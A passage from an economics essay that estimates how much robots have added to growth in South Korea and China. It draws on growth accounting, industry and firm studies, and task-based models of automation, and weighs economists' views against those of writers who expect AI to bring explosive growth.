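where b is the number of new robots a year that the existing machines can make for each robot in use, without added human labour. Dividing China's installations by its stock gives 17.5%, which looks like a value for b. But anyone can make that division for cars or refrigerators too, and it says nothing about what produced the new ones.

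If South Korea's robot stock doubled overnight, car and electronics makers would have twice as many robots as they had planned for, and would probably stop buying for years. If the robots were multiplying by themselves, installations would double instead.

Between 2018 and 2024, South Korea's stock of robots grew by about 30%, while yearly installations fell by 19%. Chinese car makers cut their installations by 12% in 2024 and raised them by 38% in 2025, although the country's total stock grew by about 15% in each year. In these figures, robot purchases follow car makers' plans much more closely than they follow the number of robots already at work.

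Outside money can also sustain fast growth for a long time, because the robot market is small compared with the world economy. Buyers spend $16.7 billion a year on robots, which is less than 0.02% of world output, or about 0.05% with the rest of each system included. Spending on full systems could grow by 20% a year for two decades, to almost forty times its present level, and still equal only about 2% of today's world output.

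Robots help to make motors, metal parts and other robots. This lowers the price of new robots, and the Japanese evidence suggests that lower prices lead to more purchases. China may have more of this feedback than most countries, since it now makes more than half of the robots it installs. The feedback is probably still modest, because robot makers belong to the metal and machinery industry, which installed only 16% of the world's new robots in 2024, and most firms in that industry make other things.

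The growth rate of a country's robot stock therefore sets neither a lower nor an upper limit on the self-expansion rate. China's stock grew by nearly 16% in 2025, but that growth took a great deal of human labour, so its robots might be able to add almost nothing on their own. A country whose machines could copy themselves quickly might still have a flat robot count if nobody wanted more of the goods they make.

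## What the installed robots have added to output in South Korea and China

Economists use growth accounting to estimate how much each input has added to a country's growth. An input's contribution is its share of total costs multiplied by its growth rate. If wages make up 60% of costs and people work 1% more hours, labour adds 0.6 percentage points to growth. The method assumes that firms keep buying an input until the last unit earns just what it costs, so the input's cost reflects how much a little more of it would produce. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is what remains after subtracting the contributions of all the inputs.

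For robots, the formula is

contribution = (yearly cost of a robot × number of robots ÷ GDP) × growth rate of the stock

A robot lasts for years, so its yearly cost is only part of its price. Cette, Spiezia and Nobile, in *The contribution of robots to productivity and GDP growth in advanced economies*, calculate it with a formula that the economist Dale Jorgenson published in 1963:

yearly cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation rate − rate of price change)

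The last term is the money an owner loses as equally good robots become cheaper. Cette and colleagues assume depreciation of 10% a year. They take the price decline from an American index for information processing equipment, which fell by almost 8% a year between 1990 and 2005. With interest at 3%, a robot costs its owner about 21% of its price each year (3 + 10 + 8).

The price should include everything needed to put the robot to work. The IFR figures for 2024 imply about $90,000 for a complete system. According to Robotics and Automation News' *IFR report*, sales in 2018 came to $16.5 billion for the robots alone and about $50 billion with software, peripherals and engineering. The larger total works out to about $118,000 for each of 422,000 robots. The table uses $100,000.

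| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in use, end of 2024 | 392,000 | 2.03 million |
| Value at $100,000 each | $39 billion | $203 billion |
| GDP in 2024, approximately | $1.87 trillion | $18.7 trillion |
| Value of robots as a share of GDP | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Yearly cost as a share of GDP | 0.42% | 0.22% |
| Growth of the stock | 4.6% a year, 2018–2024 | 15.7% in 2025 |
| Contribution to GDP growth, percentage points | 0.02 | 0.03 |

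Robots account for less than 1% of economic growth in both countries. China's robot stock grows more than three times as fast as South Korea's but is only half as large relative to GDP, so the contribution of robots to growth is similar in the two countries.

The contributions remain small under other assumptions. If the systems cost twice as much, the contributions double, to 0.04 and 0.07 percentage points. For South Korea's robot boom from 2013 to 2018, when the stock grew by about 15% a year, the same calculation gives 0.04 points. For China between 2019 and 2024, when the stock grew by 21% a year by Müller's figures, it gives about 0.03, because the stock was smaller then. Even if South Korea had doubled its whole stock in a single year, the extra robots would have added at most about 0.4% to output, and probably less, since firms put robots to their best uses first.

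Under this formula, a very high robot density is also compatible with slow growth, because robots already in place raise the level of output but only an increase in robots adds to its growth. If installations stay flat, South Korea's stock will peak at the end of 2026 and then shrink by about 2% a year. The contribution to growth would then turn slightly negative, even though the country would probably still have the highest robot density in the world.

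### What the calculation leaves out

Counting robots misses improvements in their quality. If a robot of given quality becomes 8% cheaper each year while buyers keep paying about the same per machine, each year's robots are about 8% better than the last. Adding this improvement to the growth in the number of robots raises the contribution to about 0.05 percentage points in both countries.

Growth accounting values every robot at what it costs, although many are worth far more. A car maker might pay several times the market price rather than go back to welding by hand. A factory that installs robots also often changes its layout, redesigns its products to suit them and makes fewer faulty parts, and other firms may copy what it learned. Growth accounting puts these gains into total factor productivity, where they can't be separated from gains due to better management or better roads.

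Cette and colleagues show how much these choices matter. They estimated the contribution of robots in 29 advanced economies, not including South Korea or China, in two ways. The first is the calculation above, but counting only the price of the robot and not the rest of the system. By this method, robots in Germany, which had the most robots per hour worked in the sample, added 0.0088 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2005, and 0.0036 between 2005 and 2022. In the United States, they added 0.0011 a year in the later period. These contributions are tiny because the robots are worth so little. Computers, software and telecommunications equipment were worth at least 50 times as much in 2021.

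The paper's estimate for Japan looks wrong. It puts the contribution of robots at 0.0001 points a year between 1975 and 1995, one twentieth of the German figure, though Japan had more robots per hour worked than any other country in the sample until 2011. A mistake in converting currencies or units seems more likely than a real difference of this size.

Their second method starts from statistical estimates of how productivity changed in industries that adopted robots. For Germany it gives 0.63 points a year between 1995 and 2005, about 70 times the first result. Part of the gap arises because the second method includes effects on TFP and the first does not. But both methods include the gain from giving each worker more robot capital, and their estimates of that gain still differ by a factor of 17. Cette and colleagues suspect that the IFR's prices undervalue robots, that the price index misses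 some improvement in quality, and that the statistical estimates are too high.

### The industry studies and their critics

Those estimates come from the best-known study of robots and productivity, by Graetz and Michaels. *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (2015) describes the data, which cover 14 mainly manufacturing industries in 17 developed countries, including South Korea, from 1993 to 2007. The published version, *Robots at Work* (2018), concludes that greater use of robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Their IZA summary, *Robots at work boosting productivity without killing jobs*, puts the contribution to GDP growth at 0.37 points, more than a tenth of the total.

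A simple comparison of industries could mislead, because an industry that is growing anyway has more money for robots. Graetz and Michaels therefore built an index of the share of each industry's work that robots could take over. An industry's recent success should not affect the index, which reflects the nature of the work. Industries that scored high later installed more robots, and their productivity rose faster. Before robots arrived, their productivity had not grown significantly faster than in other industries, which is good evidence that they did not install more robots simply because they were already growing faster. Something else could still have favoured these industries after 1993, such as computer-controlled machine tools or the moving of routine work abroad.

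Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2024), in *Robots at work*, found a more damaging weakness. The original sample mixes industries that adopted robots with others that hardly use them. Comparing car making with an industry that hardly uses robots picks up every difference between the two, not just the robots. When Bekhtiar and colleagues looked only at industries that were adopting robots, the effect on labour productivity fell by half.

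EconPol, a European network of research institutes, reported an earlier version of this work, which estimated that without robots, productivity in the whole economy would have been 2% lower in 2007. That is about 0.14 points a year over the 14 years from 1993. For 2008 to 2015, the same analysis found no significant effect on prices or wages, and found a positive effect on productivity only after the researchers accounted for the age of the workforce. Finding no significant effect over eight years that include a financial crisis does not show that there was none. But Derick Almeida and Tiago Neves Sequeira, in a 2024 paper that Cette and colleagues discuss, extended the original data to 2017 and also found that the effect shrank by more than half from the first decade to the second.

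The effect may have shrunk because the most useful robots came first. Graetz and Michaels warn of diminishing returns in *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*, and South Korea's growth indicates how strong these must be. In the estimates that Cette and colleagues use, one more robot per million hours worked raises hourly output in robot-using industries by about 14%. South Koreans work roughly 53 billion hours a year, so the doubling of the stock to 300,000 robots between 2013 and 2018 added nearly 0.6 robots per million hours each year. At that rate, robots alone should have raised productivity in robot-using industries by about 8% a year. These industries produce a little over a third of South Korea's output, so robots would have added almost 3 percentage points a year to national growth. The whole economy grew by about 3% a year in that period, which leaves next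 to nothing for education, other machinery and everything else. The 14% estimate comes from places where robots were scarce, and it cannot hold in South Korea, where they are most common.

The table puts the estimates side by side.

| Method | Place and period | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of robots alone, Cette and colleagues | Germany, 1995–2005 | 0.009 |
| Cost of complete systems | South Korea, 2018–2024 | 0.02 |
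| Cost of complete systems, with better quality | South Korea and China, recent years | 0.05 |
| Robot-adopting industries only, EconPol | 1993–2007 | about 0.14 |
| Comparison across industries, Graetz and Michaels | 17 countries, 1993–2007 | 0.36 |
| Industry estimates applied to a country, Cette and colleagues | Germany, 1995–2005 | 0.63 |

The cost-based estimates are probably too low because they exclude the gains from reorganising production. The two highest estimates are probably too high for today's economies. The true figure could plausibly be 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points for either country, but nobody has measured it precisely. Growth of 30% a year would need a contribution about fifty times the highest estimate in the table.

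Japan's record is also evidence against the idea that robots bring lasting acceleration. With their second method, Cette and colleagues estimate that robots added 0.78 points a year there from 1975 to 1995, subtracted 0.12 points over the next decade, and added nothing from 2005 to 2022. Japan still had one of the world's largest robot stocks, but the stock had stopped growing.

### Firms that buy robots and firms that do not

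Studies of individual firms often find much larger gains. *Robots and Firms*, a 2021 study of Spanish manufacturers by Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka, found that adopting robots raised a firm's output by 20% to 25% within four years. But it also found that the firms that bought robots were already larger and more productive. A firm with a full order book buys robots because it is expanding, so researchers who don't compare firms carefully will attribute that expansion to the robots. The study compared firms that were similar before some of them bought robots, but researchers cannot observe everything a manager knows about next year's orders.

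A second problem in going from firms to countries is that a firm's growth can come partly at its competitors' expense. Cette and colleagues cite a Dutch study covering 2009 to 2020, by Daron Acemoglu, Hans Koster and Ceren Ozgen, in which firms that adopted robots produced more and used more hours of labour while their competitors did worse. Suppose two firms of equal size make up an industry. One buys robots and grows by 20%, and the other loses customers to it and shrinks by 14%. The industry has grown by only 3%, so studying the first firm alone would overstate the gain almost sevenfold.

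Researchers often use customs records to identify which Chinese firms have robots. Haichao Fan, Yichuan Hu and Lixin Tang did so in a 2021 paper, *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China*, which found that firms facing higher minimum wages were more likely to adopt robots. But customs records cover only imports, so a firm whose robots are all Chinese-made counts as having none. This matters more now that Chinese suppliers sell more than half of the robots installed in the country.

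Regional studies avoid part of the problem with competitors because they include firms in the region that lose business as well as those that gain it. *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, a 2022 working paper by Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang, compared Chinese workers in places with different mixes of industry. Workers did worse where the local industries were the kind that adopted robots. A typical difference in exposure to robots (one standard deviation) went with a fall of about 7.5% in employment and 9% in hourly pay. The study measures outcomes for workers, not output, and cannot capture gains to customers elsewhere. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese robots only do jobs for which no worker can be found.

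The industry data of Graetz and Michaels are useful for South Korea mainly because they include the country. Their estimate of 0.36 points is an average over 17 countries, most of which had far fewer robots than South Korea.

### Where the growth came from

Robots explain little of the two countries' growth. Economists were already debating its other sources in the 1990s, before robots were common. In *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), Alwyn Young did the growth accounting for four East Asian economies. South Korea's output outside farming grew by 10.3% a year between 1966 and 1990. Labour contributed about 4.5 points of this, as more people took jobs, moved from farms to factories and stayed longer at school. Capital contributed another 4.1 points. TFP growth contributed the remaining 1.7 points, a respectable but not unusual rate by international standards.

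Paul Krugman had already made Young's findings famous in a 1994 essay, *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*. He compared East Asia's growth with that of the Soviet Union, which had also grown quickly by mobilising workers and building factories before slowing. A country can double the share of its people who work, or the share of income it invests, but it cannot keep doubling them, so Krugman predicted that growth in East Asia would slow too.

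Critics challenged Young's argument in two ways. In a 2002 paper, Chang-Tai Hsieh used prices to check Young's growth accounting. If a country accumulates capital without becoming more productive, the return on that capital should fall. In Singapore it had not fallen, and Hsieh's estimate of TFP growth there was more than two percentage points a year higher than Young's. But the two methods gave similar estimates for South Korea, so Young's result there holds up well.

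Richard Nelson and Howard Pack objected to growth accounting in 1999. South Korean firms had to learn how to make ships, steel and chips, and could not otherwise have used so much new machinery profitably. If investment and learning depend on each other, no calculation can neatly divide growth between them. The objection also applies to robots. A factory that learns to organise its work around robots gains from the combination, but growth accounting credits the robots only with their cost. Still, the objection doesn't make the total gain any bigger than the growth that took place.

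China's growth also relied heavily on investment and on moving people out of farming. Young's *Gold into Base Metals* (2003) corrected the official figures for 1978 to 1998 and estimated that TFP outside agriculture grew 1.4% a year, rather than the 3% those figures implied. The correction is controversial because it depends on how one adjusts for inflation. In a 2020 World Bank paper, Loren Brandt and colleagues estimated that TFP growth fell from 2.8% a year in the decade before the global financial crisis to 0.7% a year in 2009–2018, when China's robot stock grew many times over.

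South Korea's figures are similar. In its 2025 projections, the Korea Development Institute, a state-funded research body, assumed that total factor productivity would grow 0.6% a year, about the average for the previous decade.

These numbers give a rough ceiling for the contribution of robots. If robots had caused all of South Korea's TFP growth, leaving none for better chips, schools or management, they would have contributed about 0.6 points a year, including the 0.02 points for their cost. The same reasoning gives about 0.7 for China. The ceiling could be too low if something else was dragging productivity down at the same time, such as wasteful lending to property developers in China. But for robots to have added even two points of growth, the drag would have had to be larger than most economists think plausible.

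Longer-run results for other countries are similar. *Growth Factors in Developed Countries* (Cette, Devillard and Spiezia, 2021) attributes labour productivity growth in 30 economies between 1960 and 2019 mainly to education, total factor productivity and capital other than robots and information technology.

### Returns on capital, wages and idle factories

Returns on capital are a more direct test of whether machines have begun to replace labour throughout the economy. In the formula Trammell and Korinek use, returns fall when the number of machines grows faster than the number of workers, unless machines can also do the workers' jobs.

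Chong-En Bai, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Yingyi Qian estimated in 2006 that capital in China had earned around 20% a year since the late 1990s, despite very high investment. Since then, the country has had to invest more and more for the same increase in output. It invests roughly 40% of its GDP. When the economy grew by 10% a year, that meant about four yuan of investment for each extra yuan of yearly output. At 4.6% growth, it means almost nine. South Korea invests about 30% of GDP, and its investment for each extra won of yearly output has risen from a little over three won, when growth was 9%, to twelve won at the 2.5% average growth of 2021–2025.

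The ratio is a crude measure because it would rise in any ageing country, as more investment goes to replacing old equipment and fewer new workers arrive to use what is added. Much of China's investment also went into flats and railways, which have little to do with robots. But the ratio has moved as one would expect if capital still needs people to work with it.

Wages also give little sign that robots have replaced workers on a large scale. If they had, wages should have made up a shrinking part of national income, but in both countries labour's share rose during the 2010s, when robot stocks were growing fastest. Robots may still have lowered labour's share in particular factories, and Cette and colleagues cite studies from France and Spain in which they did. Any such effect in South Korea and China was too small, or too confined to manufacturing, to outweigh rising wages and the growth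 of services. South Korea's labour share may well fall in 2026, but that would be weak evidence of automation, because soaring memory-chip prices raise profits whether or not factories use robots.

A critic of these calculations could object that robots may have made Chinese factories much more productive, but the extra goods cannot find buyers. China certainly has excess capacity. According to official statistics, its industry used only about 75% of its capacity in 2024. Producer prices began to fall in October 2022 and were still below their year-earlier level at the end of 2025. Makers of electric cars, batteries and solar panels repeatedly cut prices to keep their plants busy, and profits at large industrial firms fell in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

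Idle capacity is far too small to hide explosive growth. If every factory went from 75% of capacity to 100%, which no industry could sustain, industrial output would rise by a third. Industry makes up roughly 30% of China's economy, so the result would be a one-time rise in GDP of about 10%. Falling prices do not hide the output either, because real GDP is meant to measure quantities. If a car maker sells 20% more cars at prices 20% lower, its revenue falls by 4% but its real output rises by 20%. Statisticians do not always measure prices well, especially when products improve quickly, so they could be missing some growth, but they would have to be missing a great deal for the true growth to be explosive.

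Price wars matter more for the idea that robots could multiply by reinvestment, because someone has to keep paying for the next round of machines. When competition forces firms to pass the gains from automation to customers, the firms have less profit to spend on new plant. Chinese firms have kept investing with help from state banks and local governments, and this support has probably added to the glut. Such an industry can install robots at a record rate, as China's did in 2025, while each new robot earns less than the one before.

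### Robots and the shrinking workforce

Robots in the two countries most plausibly make up for some of the decline in the number of workers. The Star's *As China's population falls, 300,000-strong robot army keeps factories humming* (2025) quotes analysts who think robots are helping to offset the decline of the workforce. China's population fell by 1.39 million in 2024, but the number of people aged 16 to 59, which is more relevant here, fell by nearly 7 million because the generations now reaching retirement are much bigger than those starting work.

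China's robot stock rose by about 270,000 in 2024. If each robot does the work of three people because it runs for several shifts, the added robots did the work of about 800,000 people, or one in eight of the workers China lost. Growth accounting gives a similar answer. The number of people in work in China fell by about 0.4% a year over the decade to 2024. Because labour earns a little over half of national income, this reduced growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year. The 0.03 points that robots added offset about a sixth of that.

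South Korea's robots do less to fill the gap, because the country already has so many and adds so few. Its stock grew by about 8,000 in 2025, which would replace 24,000 workers on the same assumption. Statistics Korea expects the population aged 15 to 64 to shrink by more than 300,000 a year over the decade from 2022. So far, the country has filled the gap mainly by employing more women and older people, and total employment rose from 27.1 million in 2019 to 28.6 million in 2024.

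Robots may matter more than this in the factories that use them. A shipyard or car plant that cannot hire welders might have to turn down orders if it had no robots, and its suppliers would lose business too. Calculations based on average costs miss such cases. Even if these cases made the true contribution ten times the accounting figure, it would be about 0.2 percentage points a year in South Korea and 0.3 in China. South Korea's growth rate has risen by more than ten times that much since 2025, mainly because of the chip boom.

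## Why automating part of the work gives a limited gain

Robots add little to growth at today's costs, but they might add much more if they became so good that their work cost almost nothing. The gain would depend on the work they still could not do. A car factory presses panels, welds them into a body, paints it, fits the seats and wiring, and inspects the result. If welding became free, the factory would still need people to fit the seats, and extra welding would not make up for missing seats.

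Economists describe this limit with a task model, in which output needs many different tasks and doing more of one makes up poorly for doing less of another. A weak link is a necessary task that stays slow or costly and so limits total output, however cheap the other tasks become.

### What free tasks add to output

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, combine the tasks with a constant-elasticity formula. In a simplified form it is

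Y = [Σ aᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i done, and aᵢ is that task's importance. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited amount of a single task makes output unlimited. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite even when some tasks are unlimited. Trammell and Korinek's formula for capital and labour has the same form, and its ρ of −1 corresponds to a σ of one half.

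When σ is one half, the formula reduces to

1/Y = Σ aᵢ/Yᵢ

This works like adding up the legs of a journey. If a trip takes ten hours and three of them are on a train, an instant train cuts the trip to seven hours, and a traveller can make 10/7 as many trips as before. In the same way, making tasks free when they account for a share s of total costs multiplies output by 1/(1−s). For other elasticities the multiple is

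(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here "free" means that machines do an unlimited amount of the tasks at no cost. The result also assumes that the people and machines doing the other tasks stay as they are.

Suppose that manufacturing makes up 27% of GDP, roughly its share in South Korea, and that half of it becomes free. Then s is 0.135, and with σ at one half, output rises by a factor of 1/0.865, a one-time gain of about 16%. Spread over 20 years, the gain adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, so an economy that would have grown by 2.5% a year grows by about 3.2% and then goes back to 2.5%. Making all of manufacturing free would add 37%, or 1.6 points a year for 20 years. That would be a historic boom for a rich country, but growth would still be far below 30% a year.

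The gain depends heavily on σ. Automating the same half of manufacturing adds about 6% to output when σ is 0.3 and 55% when it is 0.75. Nobody can observe σ directly. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, partly because a survey of the research by Gechert and colleagues found that value for the elasticity between capital and labour. Other studies they cite find 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat all of these estimates as upper limits because they include the effect of firms handing more tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

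The history of computing is also consistent with σ being below 1. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its owners should be earning a growing share of national income. In the United States, that share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on it, even though they use vastly more.

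The gains from making cognitive work free are small for the same reason. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would add about 2% to output with σ at one half, and less with σ at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti calculate a gain of 18% if AI did half of all paid work, or about a third of GDP, for free. In an essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Charles Jones gives a similar figure, 19%, for a larger share of the economy. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post on the Conversable Economist blog by that journal's managing editor, reports that Jones's essay assumes AI replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives 19% for that share only if σ is about 0.2, so he was assuming even tighter bottlenecks.

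### The level of automation and the rate of automation

Each round of automation gives only a one-time gain, and economies have grown steadily for 150 years because automation continued. Growth depends mainly on how quickly machines take over more tasks, more than on the share of tasks they already do.

The economist Joseph Zeira published an early model of this in 1998. In it, machines can take over tasks one by one, and output is

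Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour and α is the share of tasks that machines do. If A grows at a rate g, output per worker grows at g/(1−α) in the long run. Automation should therefore make growth permanently faster. With g at 1.2%, output per worker grows by 1.8% a year when machines do a third of the tasks and by 2.4% when they do half. It should also raise the share of income that goes to owners of capital. But machines took over a great many tasks during the twentieth century, while growth and the capital share in the United States stayed roughly constant.

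*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) resolved the puzzle by assuming that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, whereas Zeira's formula implies that it is exactly 1. Tasks that machines do well become cheap and take up a shrinking share of total spending, while newly automated tasks take their place. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, economic growth can stay constant.

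Suppose people do 1,000 tasks and machines take over 2% of the remainder every year. That is 20 tasks in the first year but only about ten a year after 35 years, when half of them are left. Growth need not slow, because the workers are concentrating on fewer tasks and can do more of each. If people do not get any better at the individual tasks, output per worker grows at roughly

x ÷ (1 − σ)

where x is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year. Jones and Tonetti put x at 1.7% for American business since 1950. With σ at 0.3, this gives growth of 2.4% a year, close to the actual record.

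A country where machines do 80% of tasks but take over no new ones will soon grow slowly, while one where machines start at 40% and take over more quickly will grow fast. This is another reason South Korea's record robot density is a poor guide to its growth. For output per worker to grow by 30% a year, machines would have to take over about 17% of the remaining human tasks every year, ten times the historical American rate.

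### Machines and workers in the United States since 1950

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti wanted to find out how much of past growth came from automation. They used official productivity data for American business as a whole from 1950 to 2023, for farming over almost the same period, and for car making, computers, software and retail from 1987 to 2017. The data do not show which tasks machines were doing, so they asked ChatGPT. It listed 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry and estimated how far machines had taken over each one in different years, which Jones and Tonetti call their "heroic measurement".

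By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in American business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Yet capital received only 42% of income that year. Workers received more than half for doing the remaining fifth of the tasks, as one would expect if those tasks are weak links.

Jones and Tonetti infer productivity from the automated share by assuming that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They find that in business as a whole, the productivity of machines at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than the productivity of workers at theirs. The gap was at least 5.5 points in car making, the industry with the longest history of using robots, but total factor productivity (TFP) there grew only 1.7% a year.

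In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating a task does not raise productivity at first, because a firm switches to a machine when it becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already had, 87% of later TFP growth would have been lost. In car making, stopping in 1987 would have eliminated 57% of later TFP growth. Better welding robots alone would soon have made little difference, because the rest of the car would have cost as much as before.

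These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation. If the true rate was half that estimate, the gap for business as a whole falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the gap for software becomes negative. Nobody knows whether a language model can judge how far factories had automated a task in 1957, and Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to check its consistency. The qualitative point is safer, since it requires only that σ is below 1 and that machines improve faster than people.

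### The simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then use the model to project the future. Research leads to better machines, which take over more tasks in both production and research, and higher output funds further research. In the slower of two scenarios, machines keep improving at the rate they have in American business as a whole. In the faster one, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where their productivity grew 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers' did.

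With the slower version, growth in income per person rises from 2% to only about 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. For the next 75 years, the results are almost the same whether machines will eventually be able to do everything or people will always have to do 3% of tasks. After that, growth explodes if machines take over the last tasks. Otherwise, it falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

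With the faster version, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Before 2060 income becomes infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy could do that, of course, but it means that growth in the model passes 30% a year and keeps accelerating. Whether it explodes depends on a number that they call Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds back into more growth. It is approximately

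Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of workers + x/(1−σ)) ÷ growth of total output

Growth explodes when the formula gives a value above 1. The slower version gives (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 1, and the faster one gives (0.5 + 1.43 × 4)/3, or about 2. The formula does not include the level of automation.

The projections have changed with each version of the work. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5 and projected output 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060, warning that the results would change. In May, the slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) showed growth reaching 13% in the faster scenario. According to a July post on the blog Bayesian Investor about a later text of the paper, growth reaches that rate by 2040. This is the highest growth Jones and Tonetti report for that date, but it is less than half the threshold for explosive growth.

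The best-known advocates of the weak-links argument accept that growth could explode. Jones argues that this requires automating "the vast majority" of weak links, which will take decades. His example is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after driverless vehicles completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

### Whether freed workers can do the remaining tasks

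Binder (2026), a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, objects in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that automation frees workers to do the remaining tasks. If people must still handle one task in 20, he argues, the workers from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers. He is writing about a future in which AI can do people's thinking work and can therefore also control robots.

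The 16% gain from free manufacturing and Binder's twentyfold gain both fit the expression 1/(1−s), which is 1.16 when s is 13.5% and 20 when s is 95%. But the reasoning behind them differs. The 16% gain comes from tasks that can partly replace one another, while everyone outside the automated factories keeps doing the same work. Binder's gain comes from production in fixed proportions, where no task can replace another and the whole gain comes from people changing jobs.

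When the freed workers spread evenly over the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1−s) times as many people, so the whole multiple becomes

(1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

The table shows the results of both formulas for both cases. For simplicity, the calculations treat labour as the only cost, so s is also the share of workers freed.

| Elasticity, σ | 13.5% of work free, workers stay | 13.5% free, workers move | 95% free, workers stay | 95% free, workers move |
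|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 1.23 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 1.34 | 20 | 400 |

Moving workers to the remaining tasks makes an enormous difference when machines do nearly everything, but only a modest one when they do a little more than before. With 13.5% of the work free, even perfectly mobile workers raise output by at most 34% in this table, or about 1.5% a year over 20 years. Binder's objection is therefore strong against applying the simple formula to near-complete automation, but much weaker against using it to explain South Korea and China today. The objection also doesn't undermine Jones and Tonetti's simulations, because workers in them do move to the remaining tasks.

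A hypothetical Korean car plant employs 4,000 people and builds 300,000 cars a year. Robots take over the jobs of the 1,000 workers who weld and paint. If those workers leave, the plant still builds 300,000 cars, but with 3,000 people. If they all move to final assembly and the company extends the line, the plant can build 400,000. In the first few months, the assumption that workers stay put is more realistic, because retraining people and building a longer line take time. Over ten years, Binder's assumption that workers move is more realistic, but the company will only extend the line if it can sell another 100,000 cars. Otherwise the workers retire or find other jobs, and the gain appears as extra output elsewhere in the economy.

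The remaining tasks may suit workers displaced by automation. Jones and Tonetti point to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking, seeing and handling objects, are hard to automate. If those are the last tasks to be automated, most people could do them after a little training. But if the last tasks are those of electricians and toolmakers, who take years to train, most displaced workers could not take them over quickly.

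A real Korean plant is far from the twentyfold gain because people still do so much of the work. Robots in car plants took over most spot welding and spray painting long ago, so the output figures already include much of that gain. People still do most of the final assembly. If the remaining human tasks take half of the labour, moving everyone to them can only double production. South Korea's factories employ roughly 3.5 million people, on IFR's figures. To be in Binder's position, they would have to be able to make everything they make now with 175,000.

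### Why the two camps expect such different futures

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. The model measures the pattern of past automation and extends it, which will not persuade anyone who thinks the last few years have broken that pattern.

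Coey suggests several changes that would speed up growth in the model. The most important for robots is to let research go to the most profitable tasks. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task at once. In a real economy, a task that limits the rest of production becomes very expensive, and anyone who automates it can make a large profit. Companies are spending heavily on robot hands for this reason. But car makers have had the same incentive for decades, because fitting a wiring harness into a car has long been costly. The American figures therefore already include any gains this incentive produced.

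Coey's other suggestions concern AI more directly. AI could help to design better AI, a loop that the model cannot represent because it treats all ideas alike. It could also make scientists better at finding and combining earlier results, which would change the historical relationship between research spending and new ideas. AI systems could also act as a new kind of worker whose numbers grow with investment, which would remove the main drag on growth in the model. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

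The blogger Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour, and the dispute is about when general-purpose robots will arrive, which is probably the best description of it. However, the 2030 date assumes that AI's recent progress at thinking tasks will extend to physical ones, and the blogger says little about how quickly anyone could build and install the robots.

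Erdil and Besiroglu also think bottlenecks are unlikely to prevent explosive growth if AI can replace people in nearly all work, although they list physical bottlenecks in production among the open questions. This is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth also explodes under full automation. The writers who expect explosive growth mostly discuss what happens once machines do nearly all tasks, while the economists mostly discuss how long it will take to reach that point. People still do much of the work in South Korea and China, so the two countries provide evidence only about how long it will take.

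### Services, physical output and the tasks that stay with people

Binder forecasts physical output and does not convert it into GDP. MacAskill and Moorhouse warned that GDP could understate an industrial explosion. As goods become cheap, services such as haircuts take up a growing share of spending, which economists call cost disease.

Suppose that goods make up 30% of an economy and services 70%, and that the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is one half. Suppose also that the output of goods doubles every year while the output of services stays constant.

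| Year | Output of goods | GDP | Growth of GDP in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1.18 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.29 | 10% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.36 | 5% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.39 | 3% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.41 | 1% |

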